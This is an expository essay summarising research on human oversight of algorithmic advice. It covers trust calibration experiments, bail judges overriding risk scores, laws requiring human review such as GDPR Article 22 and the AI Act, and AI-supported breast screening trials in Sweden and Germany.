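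Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion when people who see an algorithm make errors lose more trust in it than the errors justify. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) summarises earlier research on how a few visible errors can sharply reduce trust, after which people may refuse to use an algorithm even if it performs better than the alternative.

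The quiz team's reaction may have been reasonable rather than a case of algorithm aversion, because an AI that gives a wild guess 90 per cent confidence may well buzz in too early again. Muting did not stop the AI from suggesting answers to the second kind of question, so a team could distrust its timing and still use its knowledge. Lee and See would call this specific trust. To tell whether people overreact to an error, researchers need a standard for how much the error should change people's view of the AI.

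Biswas and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose someone believes that an AI is right 70 per cent of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. If the next answer is wrong, the record becomes seven out of eleven, so she should lower her estimate to about 64 per cent. To find out how firmly participants held their beliefs, the researchers asked them at the start how one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate.

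In the experiment, 240 participants worked on three tasks in random order: finding grammatical errors, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. The AI gave scripted answers that were right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

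Their estimates moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. In the example above, the estimate would move three points instead of six. On average, then, participants reacted too little to what they saw, whereas algorithm aversion implies that people react too much to errors. Both can be true. A scripted mistake in a grammar exercise is less memorable than mistaking Christ for Willy Wonka. The main estimate also combines the AI's right answers with its wrong ones, so it could hide a stronger reaction to errors.

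Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher that participants rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next, before seeing it do any of that task. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake because a rational person would start afresh with each task. That standard is debatable, since a system's performance on one task can be some evidence of how well its makers built it. But the carry-over was misleading in this experiment because the AI's accuracy differed so much between tasks. A shop employee who has seen an agent find hundreds of orders without a mistake could make the same error when the agent starts to judge complaints.

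Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability. Their belief about the AI's accuracy had the stronger effect. So when people misjudge that accuracy, or are slow to revise their view of it, this affects who does the work as well as how they feel about the AI.

### What the remedies achieve

Designers have tried to help people judge AI answers better by adding explanations and confidence scores, stating the system's limits, and requiring people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. None of these has a large and well-established effect on how well the team performs.

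Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suspected that the design of the experiments had contributed to this result. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants typically had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no way to learn which answers were right. People at work, such as radiologists who use AI advice or office staff with an AI team member, may use the same system for months.

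Only ten of the 74 studies included set-ups that told participants the right answers during the task. When participants got explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.31. When they got both, the combination did better by 0.30, although the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help people only if feedback lets them learn when the AI is reliable. This is plausible, but it rests on 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The researchers call the evidence tentative.

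In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. Improvement over people alone is a weaker test, because persuasive explanations from an accurate AI will raise people's scores even if they never learn to spot its errors. The quiz tournament suggests that people often look at the wrong features of an explanation. Players preferred explanations with quotation marks and wording close to the question, though neither was a good sign that the answer was right. They did better with explanations that cited specific clues from the question, which helped them abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often, according to Gor and colleagues.

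Confidence scores made no significant difference in the 2024 review either. One problem is that scores from different systems may not mean the same thing. In the tournament, players had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent. Players rarely chose between answers by their confidence scores, and when they did, they were right only about half the time.

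Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether telling people about a system's limits helps. They showed 418 people in Britain an AI that assessed pictures of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. Some participants first learned that rotating or slightly blurring a picture could greatly change the AI's assessment. Others saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the AI on each of 15 cases.

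The warning had a small effect on how well people's trust matched the AI's accuracy, and only by some of the researchers' measures of accuracy. The set of cases people saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in this match, and the introductions added only about 3 per cent. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. The gap between trust and accuracy would therefore vary even if everyone gave the same trust ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained about 6 per cent of the variation and the introductions another 5 per cent.

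Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which lesions were malignant. The study measured only ratings, so it does not show whether a warning would change anyone's decision.

People who have to answer before they see the AI's suggestion cannot simply copy it. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance and could improve the joint result, even when people also got explanations. But answering first may make people more stubborn. In the tournament, all the players answered first, and when one AI then agreed with a wrong answer, they usually kept it. No group saw the AI's suggestions first, so the tournament cannot show whether answering first contributed to this. An employer would also have to pay for the extra time people spend answering every case in full.

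### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

All these remedies assume that an AI's answer is either right or wrong and that people should trust it accordingly. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many decisions don't fit this assumption. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the AI was perfectly calibrated about which path was shorter, but he might have done better to ask about shelter or to turn back.

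Benk and Sokol accept that calibrated trust is useful where the goal and the options are clear. They object that researchers have extended the idea to medical, legal and financial decisions without checking whether the same conditions hold. In such cases nobody may ever know which choice was right. People may also work out what they want only while deciding, and the AI can influence them as they do. Experiments that score participants against a correct answer may have to leave out the hardest part of the decision, which is working out what the problem is.

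There are also doubts about how studies measure trust. Benk and Sokol point out that studies use how often people follow an AI's advice to measure both trust and reliance, which are different things. Questionnaires may not isolate trust either. Ventura and colleagues asked people separately how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. The answers were so similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, that people may not have distinguished between the questions.

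One reply is that researchers should define the decisions in their experiments more precisely, by stating what each outcome is worth and what information the participant has. They can then compare the participant's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This deals with much of the measurement problem, because researchers can score what people decide without needing their opinion of the AI. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has settled the goals and the options. They also concede that their own alternative, judging how well people reached a decision, is hard to apply. Few people would call the hiker's choice a success after he hurt his head, even if he had made it carefully.

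The objection doesn't apply to the bird pictures or the quiz, where every question had a correct answer. On a refund desk, it applies only to some cases. Whether a customer forged a receipt is a matter of fact, so a shop can count how often its staff wrongly accept the agent's answer. But whether to refund a loyal customer a week after the deadline depends on what the shop wants to achieve. Until the managers decide that, nobody can say whether an employee was right to overrule the agent.

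## Bail judges and laws that give a person the last word

In the United States, the law may define what counts as a good bail decision. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. In one large mid-Atlantic city, judges must release most defendants and may consider only the risk that someone will miss a court date or be arrested again, so they may not use bail as punishment. Researchers can therefore count missed court dates and new arrests to assess whether a judge was right to overrule a machine.

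The machine is usually a simple formula that turns facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record into a risk score, and the score into a recommendation that the judge can override for any reason. Nothing happens until the judge decides, so the judge has all the formal authority. Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on such tools in *Man and Machine* and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges may be ignoring good advice or resisting bad advice, and two detailed studies of bail seem to support opposite explanations.

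### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm rated each defendant from 1 to 6, separately for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new arrests and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

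The judges also received facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant had a home or a telephone, and any warning from a pretrial officer. They generally decided from this report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes by video link. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

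A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did will override it often, even if her ranking of who is most dangerous matches the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of her defendants, they ask what would have happened if the city had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. The better predictor is the one with the lower rate of missed court dates and new arrests among the people released.

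Comparing a judge with an algorithm is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released 70 of the same people, including 9 of those 12, plus ten people whom she detained. The algorithm's total would be 9 if all ten behaved and 19 if none did. Her 12 lies between the two, so nobody can tell from the court's records which of them did better. This is called the selection problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. Angelova and colleagues applied these two extreme assumptions to the missing outcomes in real data and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

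They narrowed this range by using the judges' rota. The judge a defendant gets depends on who is on shift, so judges working at similar times see a similar mix of people. Some judges release just over 70 per cent of defendants and others more than 95 per cent. If a judge released everyone, no outcomes would be missing. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. This gave an estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. They did the same for defendants at or below each risk score, which showed how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

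By this method, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average they raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 per cent of the usual level. This result assumes that the line stays straight where there are few judges to check it. But in a more cautious version, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for the extremes beyond that, at least 87 per cent did worse. The share was about the same when the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes, so the judges weren't simply concentrating on the worst offences.

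The paper also makes a more startling but much less certain claim, that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released people at random. The released defendants had a rate of 15.9 per cent, above the estimated 14.7 per cent for all defendants, which implies that the judges tended to detain the safer ones. But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the judges as a group may have done slightly better than chance.

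### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. To find out what made the difference, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups, one probably stronger than the other. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. Counting overrides, which Aghion and Tirole suggested as a measure of real authority, would therefore not have distinguished the two groups.

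The groups differed in how they used the facts that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were also more willing to release people whom a pretrial officer had flagged as a threat, even though that flag did predict trouble. The weaker judges required money bail about ten percentage points more often, although the report had no information about what the defendant could afford. A defendant who couldn't pay stayed in jail, which the judge may not have intended. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for addiction.

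Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. Some defendants were arrested for a violent crime, such as murder or rape, while free before trial, usually after another judge had released them. Over the four shifts after they handled such a case, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

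The city's records include no judges who worked without the algorithm, so they cannot show whether it improved decisions. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this directly. Its score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history. A second formula recommends either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county showed the score and the recommendation to the judicial officer, called a commissioner, in a randomly selected half of the hearings.

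PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing at which the prosecutor asked for $300 from a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and one missed court date. His lawyer asked for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, which favoured release.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Commissioners' decisions differed from the AI recommendation 30 per cent of the time when they did not see it and 24 per cent when they did. Seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate, and they showed no clear skill at choosing which recommendations to override.

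Random selection solves the selection problem for this comparison. Nobody can see which defendants got cash bail needlessly, but the two sets of hearings should contain the same proportion of people who would behave if released on a signature bond. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants in one set get a signature bond and behave, compared with 72 in the other. The second set must then have two fewer people per 100 who got cash bail needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore calculate the difference in mistakes without knowing the total in either set.

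The algorithm never decided cases alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range when comparing it with the commissioners. Even at the end of the range most favourable to the algorithm, it would have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioners did. Llama 3, an openly available language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the commissioners.

The final results confirmed that the score had little effect. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new arrests, for example, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the score was available and 58 per cent when it was not. Yet 28 per cent of all defendants whose hearings included the score were arrested again, compared with 27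 per cent of those whose hearings did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the score predicted poorly, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The other is that cash bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants, so even perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes. Better predictions might still have spared harmless people from raising money for bail.

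### Why the two studies can both be right

In the city, the algorithm did better than most judges, but in Dane County the commissioners did better than the algorithm. Much of this contradiction comes from how the studies made their comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues used the county's recommendations unchanged. The recommendation was cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and the commissioners imposed it in 25 per cent.

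That difference alone produces errors. About 5 per cent of the defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If a rule requires cash bail from 36 people in every 100, and only 5 would commit such a crime, at least 31 are required to post cash bail needlessly, however well the rule ranks them by risk. For the commissioners, the minimum is 20. The Dane County result therefore partly reflects how cautious the county made its recommendations. The county could have made them less cautious by changing a threshold, without improving the score's predictions.

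The scores and the hearings also differed. The city had developed its score on its own defendants, and the score predicted almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Dane County's commissioners could hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue, whereas the city's judges mostly relied on a written report, so the commissioners may have had more information about each defendant that the score left out. Judges might therefore do well to follow the algorithm in the city and resist it in Dane County. A law that gives judges the last word everywhere would then help in Dane County and do harm in the city.

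### Laws that require a person

Several laws nevertheless require a person to take part in decisions, whatever that person's track record. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, the person has explicitly consented or another law authorises it. In the first two cases, people can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

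A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities say that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The EU court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court based its ruling on the score's real authority rather than the bank's formal authority. The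 court did not say how often a bank must depart from the scores to show that it does not draw strongly on them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also sets requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and courts. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither article specifies what share of the system's errors they must catch.

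These duties, unlike Article 22, do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's legislature has passed a narrower rule for employers, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947). It would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, an article on the website of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, adds that a person would have to "review and corroborate" the decision where software was the main evaluator.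 Workers could find out whether the employer had used AI and ask for the data behind the decision.

Senator Jerry McNerney's office gives the final votes as 28 to 10 in the Senate and 53 to 14 in the Assembly. In early September 2026 the bill was with Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a broader version the year before. HR Dive reported that he shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would burden even businesses using harmless tools. The duty to corroborate could make the new bill stricter than one that only required a person's approval. A manager who dismisses a warehouse worker because of a productivity score would presumably need other evidence that the score was right, although a busy one might only check that the figures add up.

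### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green thinks these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can do this, and argues that the evidence suggests they can't. The laboratory experiments described earlier, in which people with AI often did worse than the AI alone, are consistent with his argument.

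Green's second objection is that the rule makes it easier for an agency to adopt a doubtful algorithm, because the agency can point to the human overseer as the safeguard. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer for not noticing, even though she didn't choose the system and could not effectively check it.

The bail studies support part of this. The city's judges had all the powers that Article 14 requires, and most of the judges used them badly. But they erred by rejecting good recommendations, whereas Green is mainly concerned about people who fail to stop bad ones. In Dane County, the commissioners protected defendants from an algorithm that was too harsh. They would have imposed less cash bail than it recommended even if they hadn't seen its recommendations, so this protection came from their own habits rather than from any skill at checking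 the algorithm.

Blame can also change how people use a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little. Following the algorithm seems to have given the judges political cover without improving their decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a similar effect in the other direction. Recommendations of leniency increased the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, the judge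 can say that the algorithm recommended release.

### What a person can add

One reply to Green is that a person makes a decision easier to contest. An algorithm uses only the facts its designers chose, so someone has to listen when a defendant explains that he missed court because he was in hospital. Having a person listen can be worthwhile even if that person's decisions are no better than the algorithm's on average. But the defendant needs an actual chance to object. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided before the hearing and rarely asked the defendant anything, so they had the last word but heard little that could change their minds. Because a worker can't challenge a score she doesn't know about, California's provisions on notice and data could help more than the reviewer does.

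Another reply is that only a person can legitimately take responsibility for jailing someone. In a talk on the Dane County study, Imai (2025) suggests that we may want to hold a person rather than a system accountable, even if human decisions are sometimes worse. A defendant can appeal against a judge's reasons, and voters can remove a judge. This argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so evidence of poor overrides can't refute it. But it is much stronger for a judge who forms her own view than for one who signs the recommendation because that is the safer choice before an election.

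Oversight might also be a skill that organisations can teach and test. Some judges did beat the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching others to concentrate on the facts that helped those judges, such as what a defendant can afford. Where training fails, they suggest finding ways to constrain the least skilled. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated when commissioners should see or follow the Dane County recommendation, and found that doing so was worthwhile only for defendants with many risk factors. Showing it in just those cases would prevent only about one mistake in every hundred decisions.

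Green also wants evidence, but from the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show that its plan for human oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve both before the agency could start. Dane County came closer to this than most by running a randomised trial. But Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that all eligible defendants in custody would get the score from 3 January 2020. This was four years before the final report found that the score had no effect on defendants' outcomes.

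Testing individual overseers is harder still. The city's judges had about 600 cases each on average, but Angelova and colleagues found most of the estimates too imprecise to rate a single judge reliably. A company where three managers review a few dozen dismissals a year could never learn from the outcomes which of them reviewed well. It could instead give them invented cases with known errors, as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

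## Breast screening and the choice of cases for the AI

A judge has to decide every bail case, however good the algorithm's advice is, but a breast screening programme can choose which X-rays people examine. Most of the women screened are healthy, and many programmes have two radiologists examine every X-ray. AI could sort the X-rays into those that need two radiologists, those that need one, and perhaps those that need none. Large studies in Sweden and Germany have tested two ways of doing this.

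### How two radiologists settle a disagreement

A screening mammogram normally consists of two X-ray views of each breast. The radiologist who reads it either clears the woman or proposes recalling her for further tests, such as an ultrasound. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may overlook a small tumour.

In Germany, the two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and the programme recalls the woman only if the suspicion persists. One radiologist can therefore force a discussion but cannot order a recall. If both radiologists clear the woman, nobody else reviews the mammogram. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see what the first concluded, and either can refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists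 decide together.

Two readers find about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one, according to an estimate cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Even two readers miss some. Cancers that appear between two screenings, called interval cancers, generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. When researchers re-examined the women's earlier mammograms, they saw highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Double reading also takes a lot of labour, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

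### One reader for most women

The MASAI trial, run by Lång and colleagues in Skåne, enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to standard double reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara. Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total.

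The radiologists saw the score before they looked at the mammogram. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the reading, although researchers usually treat such influence as a danger. The team expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a woman was at low risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew she was at high risk. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were to switch on these marks only after reading the mammogram without them.

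Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers, recalls and workload for all the women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final result, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The brackets in the table give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

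| | With AI | Double reading without AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) | 29% more (9% more to 51% more) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% (2.0 to 2.2) | 1.9% (1.8 to 2.1) | 8% more (1% fewer to 17% more) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) | 12% fewer (35% fewer to 18% more) |

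With AI, the radiologists found 338 cancers instead of 262. They recalled 83 more women, with only seven more false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers in exchange for the saving in labour, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18 per cent increase. AI with fewer readings is therefore unlikely to be much worse than double reading, but the trial does not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

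The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, and even that difference could be due to chance. Some of the other extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found anyway. Some might never have harmed the woman, and finding those would only lead to needless treatment. Of the 76, 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, though none of the increase was in the low-grade type that most worries doctors as a source of overtreatment.

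Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that were found at screening. It would rise even if all the extra cancers found were harmless, so the increase is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems.

The radiologists often overruled the AI. Transpara put about 1 per cent of examinations in an extra-high-risk group, and the researchers told the radiologists to recall all the women in this group except where the finding was obviously a false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. Recalling them all would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled in total. Hernström and colleagues conclude that letting radiologists make the final decision kept false alarms down. Some of the 400 may have had cancers that appeared later, but nobody could know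 this when the paper came out.

The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the marks on the picture. It also used one hospital's radiologists, most of them very experienced, and one version of the software. A newer version moves more cancers into the group that gets two readers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian comparison, the newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the version used in MASAI. Both versions gave that score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers, so more than half of these cancers, which radiologists had missed, would still go to a single reader.

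### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German study, PRAIM, kept two radiologists for every woman and gave the AI a different role. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 examinations read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, tags more than half of the examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also selects about 1.5 per cent as highly suspicious, but does not show this until the radiologist has read the images. If she judges the examination normal, a "safety net" alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. The software does not classify the remaining examinations.

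Among the 260,739 women whose examinations were read with AI, the software rated 3,959 examinations as suspicious enough for an alert. It displayed the alert only if the radiologist had cleared the woman, which happened in 2,233 of them. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every eleven alerts displayed.

When a radiologist accepts an alert, the case goes to the consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. The conference cleared about half of the women whose cases reached it this way. The software can make a radiologist look again, but it can't order a discussion or a recall. Eisemann and colleagues believe that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the alerts, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and it will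 take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the women concerned had cancer.

Radiologists disagreed with the "normal" tags too. They sent 8,032 of the examinations with this tag to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

Overall, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was 2.5 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 6.5 per cent lower to 1.7 per cent higher.

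These estimates depend on a statistical correction, because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. An examination counted as read with AI if at least one of its two radiologists used the viewer. The radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they chose, and some read the normal cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four pictures together, and marks made in it did not display properly in other software at the consensus conference. This left the group without AI with more of the difficult cases and more of the cancers, which would make the AI look less useful than it was without the correction.

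To correct for this, the researchers compared examinations that had the same tag and were read by the same radiologists, and gave most weight to radiologists who often used both viewers. Before this correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000. After it, the recall rate was slightly lower with AI.

A test with a made-up treatment showed almost no effect, as it should if the correction worked. But the correction covers only the reasons for switching that the researchers knew about. A radiologist who noticed something odd in an image could still change viewers before submitting her report. MASAI's random assignment rules this out, so it is firmer evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers, but PRAIM covered far more radiologists, sites and makes of X-ray machine.

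### When a second reader is worth the cost

The case for a second reader depends on how many cancers she finds that the first would have missed. Suppose a reading costs €10 and a missed cancer costs €20,000 in later treatment and harm. These prices are invented, but the method works with any others. A second reading is worth its cost if

€10 < (misses prevented per examination) × €20,000.

If a second reading costs €10 and a missed cancer costs €20,000, the second reader has to prevent more than 0.5 misses per 1,000 examinations to be worthwhile. The average is slightly below that, at 0.44, so a programme would avoid €8.80 of harm for every €10 it spent on second readings. If a missed cancer cost €25,000, the threshold would fall to 0.4 and a second reader for everyone would be worthwhile.

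A programme can do better than either rule by using a second reader only where cancers are common. In MASAI's first 80,000 women, radiologists found 72.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations with a score of 10. A second reader would meet the threshold there by finding one additional cancer for every 145 already found. Radiologists found only 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, so a second reader would have to find more than two additional cancers for every one already found, which is hardly plausible.

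The choice between one reader and two is less clear for scores of 8 and 9. Radiologists found 4.7 cancers per 1,000 in this group, so to be worthwhile a second reader would have to find roughly one more for every nine already found. MASAI used one reader for these women, while Linköping University Hospital uses two, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, which means double reading for about 30 per cent of examinations. Both choices are defensible, because a small change in the weight given to a missed cancer would change which one is better.

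The same arithmetic can be applied to the first reader. PRAIM's radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. At the invented prices, finding them was worth €2.60 per woman, while the two readings cost €20. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent, while detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI.

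This calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found. They spent 16 seconds or less on half of the normal examinations, so they may have missed others. The calculation also leaves out the consequences of false alarms and treats all missed cancers as equally harmful. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research since 2015, found that the accuracy of screening software varies a good deal between studies but could not explain why. A programme therefore has to check among its own patients that a low score means a low risk.

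### Why showing the AI's prediction may not help

In both screening studies, radiologists saw some of the AI's output and still made the decision. An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that this is often the wrong way to combine radiologists and AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past cases. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and in some cases they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. Because many of these diseases have no definitive test, the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

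The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve them. The AI's estimates improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but made them worse when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own view, which the researchers call automation neglect. This alone could not have made their diagnoses worse, because giving useful advice a little weight is better than ignoring it. The harm came from the second mistake, which was to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

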